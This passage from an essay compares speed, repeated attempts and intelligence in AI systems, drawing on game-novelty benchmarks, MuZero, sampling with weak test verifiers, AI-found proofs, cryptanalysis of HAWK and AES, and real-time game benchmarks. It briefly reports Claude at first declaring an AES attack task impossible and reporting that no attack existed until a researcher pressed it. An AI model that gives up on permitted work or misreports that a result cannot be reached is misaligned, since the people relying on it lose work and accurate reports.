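*Freeway* is still recognisable when its cars are parked. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* proposes a harder test, in which the rules, rewards, possible actions and what the player can observe may all change abruptly at any moment. For example, a rook might start to move like a bishop halfway through a game of chess. In the proposed benchmark, a program that has learned chess first faces chess variants with shuffled pieces or different boards, and then different games such as poker and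 backgammon. It sees only five to ten demonstration games of each new set-up and receives no simulator, which makes search impossible.

The lack of a simulator matters more than the change itself. If someone programmed the new rook's moves into a traditional chess engine, it could search correctly from the next move. Its scores for positions would be out of date, because a rook that moves like a bishop is worth less, but it would still find forced wins within its search depth. The proposal argues that a perfect model of a new game solves much of the problem in advance, and it criticises earlier general game playing competitions for supplying one. But people usually learn poker from someone who explains the rules, and many would struggle to work them out from ten demonstrations without explanation, so a fair comparison would have to put people through the same test.

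The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded research on such changes through a programme called SAIL-ON, which separates the ability to detect a novelty, to characterise it and to adapt to it. One of the resulting studies, by Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, measured how much damage novelty does to strategies that cannot adapt at all. Thirty strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers then changed the payoffs in 20 different ways. They also tested ten simple poker strategies under five changes of rules. If $A_{ij}$ is strategy $i$'s score against strategy $j$ before a change and $A'_{ij}$ its score afterwards, the impact of the change on $n$ strategies is

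$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|A'_{ij}-A_{ij}\right|$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, 27 of the 30 strategies had significantly different average scores after the changes. Those that always cooperated or always betrayed varied most, with scores from about 0.35 to 0.65. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, varied much less. In poker, making the players swap hands before showing them had the largest impact, moving the average player's share of the money by about nine percentage points. The strategy that played at random had the highest average score under the new rules.

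The random player had little knowledge of poker for the new rules to invalidate, so its robustness was not a sign of skill. A large impact also need not mean that a player failed to adapt. One change gave both players equal payoffs in every round, so every strategy scored exactly half and greater intelligence could not have helped. Another change rewarded cooperating with a traitor, so strategies that habitually cooperated did better without detecting the change. These strategies were also far from superhuman, so the study is better evidence about how to measure novelty than about how the strongest programs would handle it.

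### Retraining instead of adapting

The strongest argument for speed is that a program does not need to adapt if its developers can quickly train a new one. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi and Go, with almost no adjustment between games. Starting from random play each time, AlphaZero took four hours to overtake the chess program Stockfish, less than two to overtake the leading shogi program Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Each game required its own network, so the one trained on chess could not play shogi, but developers could train a network for shogi within hours.

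Suppose the rules change every $T$ hours, training a new player takes $r$ hours, and a developer uses $s$ times as much hardware. If the work divides perfectly among the chips, the share of time for which the program is up to date is

$$1-\frac{r}{sT}$$

or zero if this is negative. With four hours of training and one change a day, the program is up to date 83% of the time. With a change every hour it never catches up on the original hardware, but on forty times as much it is up to date 90% of the time. Speed substitutes for adaptability here at a calculable price. The price is high, because four hours on AlphaZero's 5,000 chips amount to about 2.3 years of work for a single chip. Starting from the old network should often cost less, since most of chess stays the same when only the rook changes.

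Training can also become more efficient. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) attributes much of the inefficiency in long games to starting every practice game from the opening position. Several newer methods start some games from mid-game positions instead. KataGo's developers did something similar by hand when they added the ring positions, but they could choose those positions only because somebody had already found the weakness.

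Retraining works less well against a changing opponent than against changing rules. The rules of Go stayed the same throughout the attacks on KataGo, which had a perfect simulator and years of practice, but KataGo did not discover the ring trick through self-play. An attacker can also retrain. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a defender can keep up using much less computation than the attacker, but only if it sees each attack promptly and doesn't have to find it first.

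When the rules change, someone still has to notice the change and write it into the simulator. This is easy for a change to the rook but hard for a change to the delivery robot's street.

### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero removed the need to write the rules down. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a program that learns its own model of a game and searches within that. The model has three parts:

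$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns what the program has observed so far into a list of numbers, $s^0$. For each imagined action $a^k$, the function $g$ predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and a new list $s^k$. The function $f$ uses that list to estimate which action to take next, $p^k$, and how well things will eventually turn out, $v^k$. Training makes these predictions match the results of actual play. The lists don't have to describe the board or the screen, so the model can leave out whatever does not affect the choice of action.

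MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it gained as much from extra search time as a program given the true rules, even when it searched for 10 seconds per move after training with searches of about a tenth of a second. Across 57 Atari games it set a new record, but there the benefit of search was small and stopped growing at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari, in which case further search mostly explored the model's mistakes.

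MuZero learned each Atari game in 12 hours from 20 billion frames, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. A second version used only 200 million frames. It repeatedly searched its old games again for better moves using its latest network, so computation replaced some of the missing experience. Its median score was about seven times that of human testers, compared with twenty times for the first version. Three earlier methods that also used 200 million frames reached between two and four times the human score.

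The version designed to learn from less play still needed 39 days of play per game. If the rules changed after training, its model would still describe the old game. Until enough new play had corrected the model, a faster search would only find better plans for the old game. In Atari, an emulator can supply the new play within hours. A delivery robot that needed as much practice after its streets changed would have to drive for 39 days without a break. A thousand robots that shared their experience could get that much practice in an hour, but they would all be making beginners' mistakes in real traffic at the same time.

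## Can a weaker model match a stronger one by trying more often?

When a robot learns on the street, every failed attempt is a mistake in real traffic. But a language model writing a program or a proof can fail thousands of times and waste only electricity, provided something can pick out the attempt that worked. A weak model that is cheap to run might therefore match a strong one by making many attempts.

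### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.05$ and 50 attempts, this comes to about 92%. With $p=0$ it stays at zero, however many attempts the model makes. To equal a stronger model that solves the same problem on its first attempt with probability $q$, the weaker one needs

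$$k=\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. If $q$ is 0.6, that means 18 attempts when $p$ is 0.05 and 916 when $p$ is 0.001.

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt. It depends on how the model's successes are spread across problems. A model that averages 5% on single attempts may have a 5% chance on every problem, in which case 50 attempts give a coverage of 92%. But it may instead always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the others, and then its coverage stays at 5% no matter how many attempts it makes.

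### "Large Language Monkeys"

Much of the hope that repeated attempts could make up for a weak model comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested language models on mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. The table shows some of the results. SWE-bench Lite contains real bugs from published software, CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and MATH contains word problems with a definite answer.

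| Task | Model | Solved in one attempt | Coverage | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

On SWE-bench Lite, a much weaker model given 250 attempts per problem overtook the best system of the time, which solved 43% of the problems in one attempt. Repetition could also save money. With five attempts per problem, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 with one attempt per problem.

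Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. On MATH, the researchers counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right, so a tiny model with 10,000 tries may have guessed some of the answers. On CodeContests, if Gemma-2B had the same small chance of solving every problem, the formula predicts that its coverage would reach 86% after 10,000 attempts. Its actual coverage was 7.1%, because its successes were concentrated in a few problems. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, and Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had seen little code in training.

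Because problems differ so much in difficulty, coverage rises more slowly than the simple formula implies. Brown and colleagues found that it often follows

$$c \approx e^{ak^{b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each model and task. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on that scale means that the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts, which resembles the steady exchange rate Jones found between training and search in Hex. The zero scores on CodeContests show that some models have no such rate.

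Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 82.9% after 100 attempts and 98.4% after 10,000. But a user without the answer key has to choose one answer, and Brown and colleagues tried the usual methods for doing so, such as taking the most common answer or having another model score them all. Over the same increase in attempts, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

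### Tests that accept wrong answers

Programmers usually check code by running it on a set of sample inputs, and a faulty program can pass if none of the inputs exposes the fault. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts are correct and pass the tests, and another 5% are wrong but pass anyway. If the system returns the first answer that passes, the chance that this answer is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+f}=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.05}=50\%$$

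where $f$ is the share of all attempts that pass although they are wrong. After 50 attempts the system almost certainly has an answer to return, but the answer is still wrong half the time, and it would be wrong half the time after 50 million. Better tests that reduced $f$ to 0.5% would raise the figure to 91%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, turn this into a condition for when a weaker model can never catch up:

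$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes the tests})$$

The left side is the stronger model's accuracy in a single attempt. The right side is the weaker model's accuracy among the answers that pass, which more attempts cannot improve. In the example, that accuracy is 50%, so a model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead no matter how many attempts the weaker model makes.

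To see how often this happens, Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a modest set of original tests and a much larger extended set. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether those programs were correct. In one task, the model had to write a program that picks out the positive numbers from a list. One faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

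Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker, and this held across several model families. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests, so the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve depends as much on the tests as on the models.

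Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when an undetected fault does harm. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty program that passed lost up to eight. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this experiment, even though there was no charge for making attempts. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

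The best number of attempts is so low because the easy tasks are solved early. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are easy, and the model solves 90% of them per attempt and never passes with a wrong answer. On the hard half, 1% of attempts are correct and 2% are wrong but pass. After one attempt per task, only about 2% of the accepted programs are faulty. If the developer keeps trying until something passes on every task, a third are faulty. If each fault loses four points, the developer should stop after two attempts, because by then the easy tasks are nearly all finished and each further attempt at a hard one loses points on average.

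The rise in faults varied a lot between models, and was steep for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama family. When the penalty for a fault was small, the best number of attempts was much higher for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### A small model that caught up

Two years later, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) reported a more favourable result. It compared two Qwen2.5-Coder models, one with 7 billion adjustable weights and one with 32 billion. The smaller model made eight attempts at each task, and the larger model made one. If several of the smaller model's attempts passed the visible tests, the system chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest probability. That attempt counted as correct if it also passed a set of hidden tests.

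| Benchmark | 7 billion, eight attempts | 32 billion, one attempt | Speed advantage of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times |

The smaller model practically tied with the larger one on MBPP+ and scored higher on the other three benchmarks, though by less than half a point on LiveCodeBench. It also needed less than a quarter of the memory and used less energy.

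Eight attempts can take less time than one because of how a processor runs a language model. For every word or part of a word, it fetches all the model's weights from memory, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Once it has the weights, it can use them to advance several attempts together. If $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations the processor can do per second and $\beta$ the number of bytes it can fetch, then for weights that take up two bytes each, extra attempts cost almost no time until their number reaches about

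$$\frac{F}{\beta}$$

which is roughly 290 on the Nvidia B200 processors in the experiment. This is an idealised figure. In practice, eight attempts on MBPP+ took 1.73 times as long as one.

The advantage is also smaller on other machines. On two Apple laptop chips, every small model that could match a 14-billion-weight model within four attempts did so in less time than the larger model took. A 3-billion-weight model that needed sixteen attempts on LiveCodeBench was slower. The spare capacity exists only while nobody else is using the processor, so a company that serves many customers at once has less.

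These results fit Stroebl and colleagues' condition, although two of the four benchmarks are the ones they used. On MBPP+, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model reached 79.9% after 50 attempts, so its ceiling was above the 77.9% it had to match. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's score was above the ceiling of some of the models.

The comparison gives only the smaller model extra attempts and tests. When both models had eight attempts, a 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on HumanEval+. Repeated attempts let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one only when the stronger one doesn't get them too.

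Galanti and colleagues explain the success by distinguishing models that can't solve a task from models that solve it only some of the time. They compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from sixteen bits per weight to one. Its accuracy in a single attempt fell by between 2.2 and 8.3 percentage points, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 50 attempts changed by at most 1.5 points. The compressed model could still do nearly everything the original could, but less reliably, and two to four attempts made up the difference. On BigCodeBench, much of a 32-billion-parameter model's lead over a 7-billion-parameter one was also a difference in reliability. The lead was 8.7 points in a single attempt and 1.4 points in the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts.

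### Where more attempts fail

On LiveCodeBench, which uses recent competition problems, the smaller model still solved 5.7 percentage points fewer tasks within 50 attempts than the larger model. Even after 500 attempts per task, 57% of the tasks had no correct program. For those tasks, 500 failures in a row suggest that $p$ is below about 0.6%, and it may be zero. A user who has seen only failures can't know whether another thousand attempts would help.

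Repeated attempts fall short on BigCodeBench for a different reason. When Galanti and colleagues took away the benchmark's tests, the compressed 7-billion model had to write its own. After 50 attempts, it got 53.5% of the tasks right, compared with 67.9% when it had the benchmark's tests. Many of its correct and incorrect programs passed and failed the same self-written tests, so no rule for choosing between them could have worked reliably. Across the benchmarks, weak tests of this kind lowered the success rate by 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points when the model made 500 attempts. A poor rule for combining the test results lowered it by another 4.3 to 7.7 points.

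A weak model is therefore at a double disadvantage when it has to judge its own work. Galanti and colleagues hope that letting it run its code, read the errors and revise both code and tests would help, but they did not try this. Brute-force attempts at the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to measure how well a system learns new rules, similarly depend on example answers.

### Proofs with a strict checker

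Mathematics comes closest to removing the problem of wrong answers that pass. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A wrong proof of the stated theorem does not pass, so $f$ is zero and more attempts can only help. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released proofs and partial results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. A unique game is a puzzle in which every rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, is about telling apart puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once (say, at least 99%) and puzzles in which almost none can (at most 1%). The proof shows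 that this is NP-hard if the variables have enough possible values, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. If they are right, no machine can quickly find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one for many practical problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread, so people were also making progress.

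The estimated costs seem too low for the model to have found such proofs by brute force. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They think some results cost far more, including one on the Riemann zeta function, which did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

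There was also repetition across problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them, and it succeeded on 372, or about 9%. If the failures took as long as the successes, the model spent about 12,000 hours thinking, which is less than a year and a half on one subscription running day and night. No single mathematician could have attempted so many problems, and a fast system can fail on most of them and still solve hundreds. Checking was less complete than in the ideal case. Leech and colleagues count full Lean certificates for 42% of the results, and by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

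A much weaker model could not have matched the stronger one by trying more often, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of an argument. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 succeeds about once in three attempts, while one with a probability of 0.9 succeeds about once in 38,000. For 1,000 steps, the figures are once in 23,000 attempts and once in $6\times10^{45}$. Checking each step separately helps with careless errors, since the model can retry a step until it is valid. But Lean does not check whether a valid step leads towards the theorem, so the model still needs judgement to choose a direction.

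### Was the Unique Games proof a new idea?

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost unreadable without help from AI, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here represents a short string of bits by a longer one, and random noise changes some of the longer string. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the new techniques in OpenAI's proofs, this code is special because the noise seldom changes the decoded short string, yet any sufficiently rich collection of simple checks on the long string detects the noise at least one time in eight. The model needed a code with both properties to build puzzles that are hard to classify.

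The catalogue also shows how much the idea owed to earlier work. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer looked for a device with the same purpose, but they tried more complicated tests and could not fit them into a complete argument. OpenAI's model kept the tests simple and changed the noise instead. The formal proof also includes several major theorems that were already known. Mathematicians usually develop new ideas from earlier work, so the model's use of it is no reason to call the proof mere search. When Aaronson wrote, hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 results, and judging their originality fairly will take longer than a day.

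AI's May 2026 refutation of the Erdős conjecture is easier to judge because outside mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a companion paper. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed this number grows only very slightly faster than $n$. The AI found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew the tools, but nobody had expected them to matter in plane geometry. OpenAI (2026) reports that it used a general-purpose model that had not been set up to search through proof strategies. The number theorist Arul Shankar credited the model with "original ingenious ideas".

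Turturean (2026) used search more openly in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, running many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model on a question about the limits of quantum computers. Some copies looked for existing ideas, and others proposed new ones, combined them, tested them or supervised the rest. Lean checked the result. The procedure combined new ideas with fast search, and the model supplied candidates good enough to be worth testing.

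### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography also has a strict test of success, since an attack that recovers secret keys works. An international team designed HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a US government competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

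HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack on the scheme. They had not determined whether this was possible, but the model found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes most of HAWK's appeal.

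The cryptographer's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stresses that the attack uses well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. By that account, the model broke HAWK through an unusually thorough search of tools experts already had. The person in charge had studied theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices and mostly gave project-management advice, so the model made the mathematical choices.

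The model worked as a group of agents, and two of them looked into the decisive idea. One gave it up too early as infeasible. The other found a way to make it work, and after they exchanged messages, both agreed. The coverage formula applies to ideas as well as answers: if each agent has a 10% chance of persisting with a promising idea that looks hopeless, then twenty independent agents have an 88% chance that at least one will. Speed made it practical to run that many agents, but it would not have helped if none of them had been able to recognise the idea's value.

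Repetition helps little when every attempt is likely to fail for the same reason, as in Anthropic's other result. A researcher asked Claude to improve the known attacks on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, weakened to seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. At first Claude judged the task impossible, looked only for simple attacks and reported that none existed. More runs with the same approach would probably have ended the same way. The researcher told it several times, without giving technical advice, to look for something new. Three days after the last of these messages, Claude had a way of comparing intermediate results that removed the need to guess one value among 256 possibilities. With further refinements, the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still far too slow to carry out.

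Nobody can run the AES attack to check whether it recovers a key. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Anyone can check the HAWK attack within hours by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* argues that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than at producing real ones. Formal proofs could do part of the checking, but experts would still have to decide whether the formal statement describes the attack they care about.

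## What happens when the world moves while the machine thinks?

Conditions on a street change while a model thinks, unlike a mathematical conjecture. If a delivery robot keeps driving at 1.5 metres a second while it takes two seconds to decide on a turn, it begins the turn three metres further along, where a wall may block it.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of the video game *Snake* in which the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. At one point a left turn was safe, but the model playing the game took 824 milliseconds to choose it. By then the snake had moved down a square, and from there the left turn led to a fatal decoy.

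Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, put the problem into a formula. An agent that observes the world at time $t$ and thinks for a time $\Delta_t$ earns a total reward of

$$\sum_t R(a_{t+\Delta_t} \mid E_{t+\Delta_t})$$

where $a$ is the action and $E$ is the state of the environment when the action takes effect. The agent chose that action for the earlier state $E_t$, so longer thinking can improve the choice and also make it out of date. In chess the two states are the same, because the board does not change while a player thinks.

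### Winning by being first

Stock exchanges carry out orders in the sequence they arrive. When a brief imbalance opens a gap between buying and selling prices, the first trader to respond gets the best price, and the gap soon closes. High-frequency traders make their money this way. Gwern Branwen (2025), in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, points out that a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades and turn a rival's profit into a loss.

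Branwen also mentions a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. The robot sees which shape its opponent's hand is starting to form and makes the winning shape in time. A clever human player might guess the next move from earlier ones and do slightly better than chance, but the robot can win every round without guessing. Speed can therefore overcome even Knightian uncertainty in some cases, because a player that reacts fast enough doesn't need to know the odds of each move.

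In the war game *StarCraft II*, both players gather resources, build armies and direct their units at the same time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players in January 2019. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* reports that many observers attributed its success to superhuman speed and accuracy. The article largely supports this explanation but finds it hard to prove, because counting actions per minute does not measure mouse accuracy or how many of the actions matter in combat.

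DeepMind put tighter limits on a later version of AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that the game's designers had human reaction times in mind, so a program without human-like limits would in effect be playing a different game. According to Vice, this version could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, acted 110 milliseconds after seeing a frame, and had to move a camera around the battlefield as people do. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* reports that it still ranked above 99.8% of players.

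Speed was evidently not AlphaStar's only strength. It is still unclear how much speed contributed to the January victories, because the two versions differed in other ways, and the earlier one played only one of the game's three races. Branwen adds that researchers can slow a program down in a game, but outside games people would have to cope with its speed.

### How speed and intelligence replace each other

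Branwen borrows the control theory idea that a controller's speed, its intelligence, and the precision or power of its movements can partly substitute for one another. For example, a crude robot arm can perform surprisingly well if its controller corrects it every few milliseconds.

Prediction can substitute for speed when delays are short. Suppose a pedestrian walks at $v=1.5$ metres a second and can change speed or direction with an acceleration of up to $a=1$ metre per second squared. If a robot acts after a delay of $\Delta$ seconds and assumes the pedestrian has stood still, it misjudges the pedestrian's position by about $v\Delta$. If it assumes steady walking, its error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2$. To keep the error below 10 centimetres, the robot must act within 0.07 seconds if it assumes the pedestrian has stood still, but it has 0.45 seconds, almost seven times as long, if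 it assumes steady walking. After a delay of two seconds, the errors are about 3 metres and up to 2 metres, so the prediction no longer helps much.

Branwen warns that giving up intelligence for speed may become unfavourable at the extremes, since a slightly smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed. Kang and colleagues found something similar in simulated trading. They used one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares and gave better prices to language models that responded sooner. The models came from one family and had 7 or 14 billion weights, and the researchers made them faster by storing some or all of the weights less precisely.

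| Model | Average bits per weight | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |

A little compression helped the large model by making it faster with hardly any loss of judgement. Further compression cut its response time to 623 milliseconds but halved its return. The small model lost money, and it lost more when it was faster. All these models would be far too slow for real high-frequency trading, where traders compete over milliseconds or less. Still, the experiment shows that speed doesn't help a trader who makes bad trades.

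In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, a model with 3 billion weights that responded in 195 milliseconds did better than a larger one that took 354 milliseconds and a smaller one that took 142. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds gave no advantage.

### Quick answers or long plans

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared quick and slow agents in three games. The agent crosses a busy road in *Freeway*, eats apples that soon disappear in *Snake*, and cooks alongside a partner who follows a script in *Overcooked*. To make the results independent of hardware, the researchers measured time in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces. The game moved forward one step after a fixed number of tokens. If the agent had not chosen an action by then, it kept going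 in the same direction or, in *Overcooked*, stood still.

The quick agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and could choose an action at every step. The slow agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned without a time limit and then carried out a plan of several moves. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Its quick half saw the latest state of the game and could read the slow half's unfinished reasoning.

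The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The easy and hard games allowed 8,000 tokens per step, and the last two columns are for medium-difficulty games.

| Agent | Easy games | Hard games | 32,000 tokens per step | 4,000 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Slow | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Combined | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

One game of *Snake* shows why each agent failed on its own. The quick agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself within three steps. The slow agent recognised the trap, but it was still reasoning about an old position when the snake hit a wall. In the combined agent, the quick half read the slow half's warning and steered towards safer food.

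AgileThinker uses two models where the others use one, but this explains little of its advantage. When the two models had to share the same processing capacity, its average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. The slow pace of the games is a bigger concern. In a test with a real clock, each step lasted six minutes, roughly the time DeepSeek needed to generate 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker still did best in all three games, but the result may not carry over to tasks that require much faster reactions, such as driving.

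Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had language models play a war game against each other and found that the ranking changed between turn-based and real-time play. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length, won all its turn-based matches but only 21% in real time. A version of Qwen3-30B that answers without long reasoning rose from 23% to 73%. The models did not face the same opponents in both settings, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. GLM-4.6 won more than 70% in both, partly because it ran on very fast servers.

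### The same games at different speeds

Pan and colleagues measured the harm from delay more directly by running the same games at several speeds. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, contains 180 tasks from six types of game, including *Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*. Models read a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. In the normal setting, the game continues with the model's last command while the model thinks. Scores from 0 to 100 measure progress towards a target for each game.

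The researchers compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which scores given options instead of writing out an answer. The table shows each model's average score across the six types of game.

| Speed of the game | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model thinks | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal | 1.5 | 13.5 |
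| 1.5 times normal | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better in all six paused games except *River*, in which the player steers and shoots. When the games kept running while it thought, it lost almost everything.

A game that runs twice as fast has much the same effect as a model that runs half as fast, so halving Jev's speed would roughly halve its score. The paused games show what each model could do if it were infinitely fast. With its original instructions, Jev would not score much above 28 however fast it became, while a fast enough GPT-6.1-sol would approach 44. Branwen guesses that specialised chips and heavily compressed models could one day cut the time for writing a program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. The same 150-fold gain would cut GPT-6.1-sol's response time to 0.13 seconds.

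Pan and colleagues tested eleven other models at normal speed, and none averaged above 16.62. The fastest, JevK5, responded in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4. StartLux 27B scored highest but took 0.82 seconds to respond, so speed alone was not enough to play well.

### Web pages that change

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark with almost the same name, but it uses screenshots and a mouse and keyboard. It tested 12 leading models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before the bidding closes. GPT-6 Astra had the best single run, completing 44% of the tasks. It succeeded in all three attempts at 36% of the tasks.

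When the environment paused, longer reasoning improved the results of all six models examined more closely, but its effect was mixed in real time. With longer reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's results rose from 42% to 58% in paused tasks but fell from 16% to 8% in real time. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning included the ten-second limit for a move, but the model kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed.

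Tang and colleagues also varied how many tokens a model could produce per second of simulated time. Claude Opus 5, set to reason briefly, completed 30% of tasks at 32 tokens a second, 44% at 64 and 56% at 128. It reached 62% with unlimited speed, so most of the gain came from the first two doublings. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed between 54% and 60% at every speed, so extra speed helped it very little.

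Twenty-seven people also attempted the tasks. They succeeded in 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best AI system, and acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AI systems took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. On the web tasks, however, people succeeded in only 7.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 52.2%, even though people could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models had more background knowledge of such tasks and processed detailed rules faster. People who act quickly may still be slow to work out what an unfamiliar web page requires.

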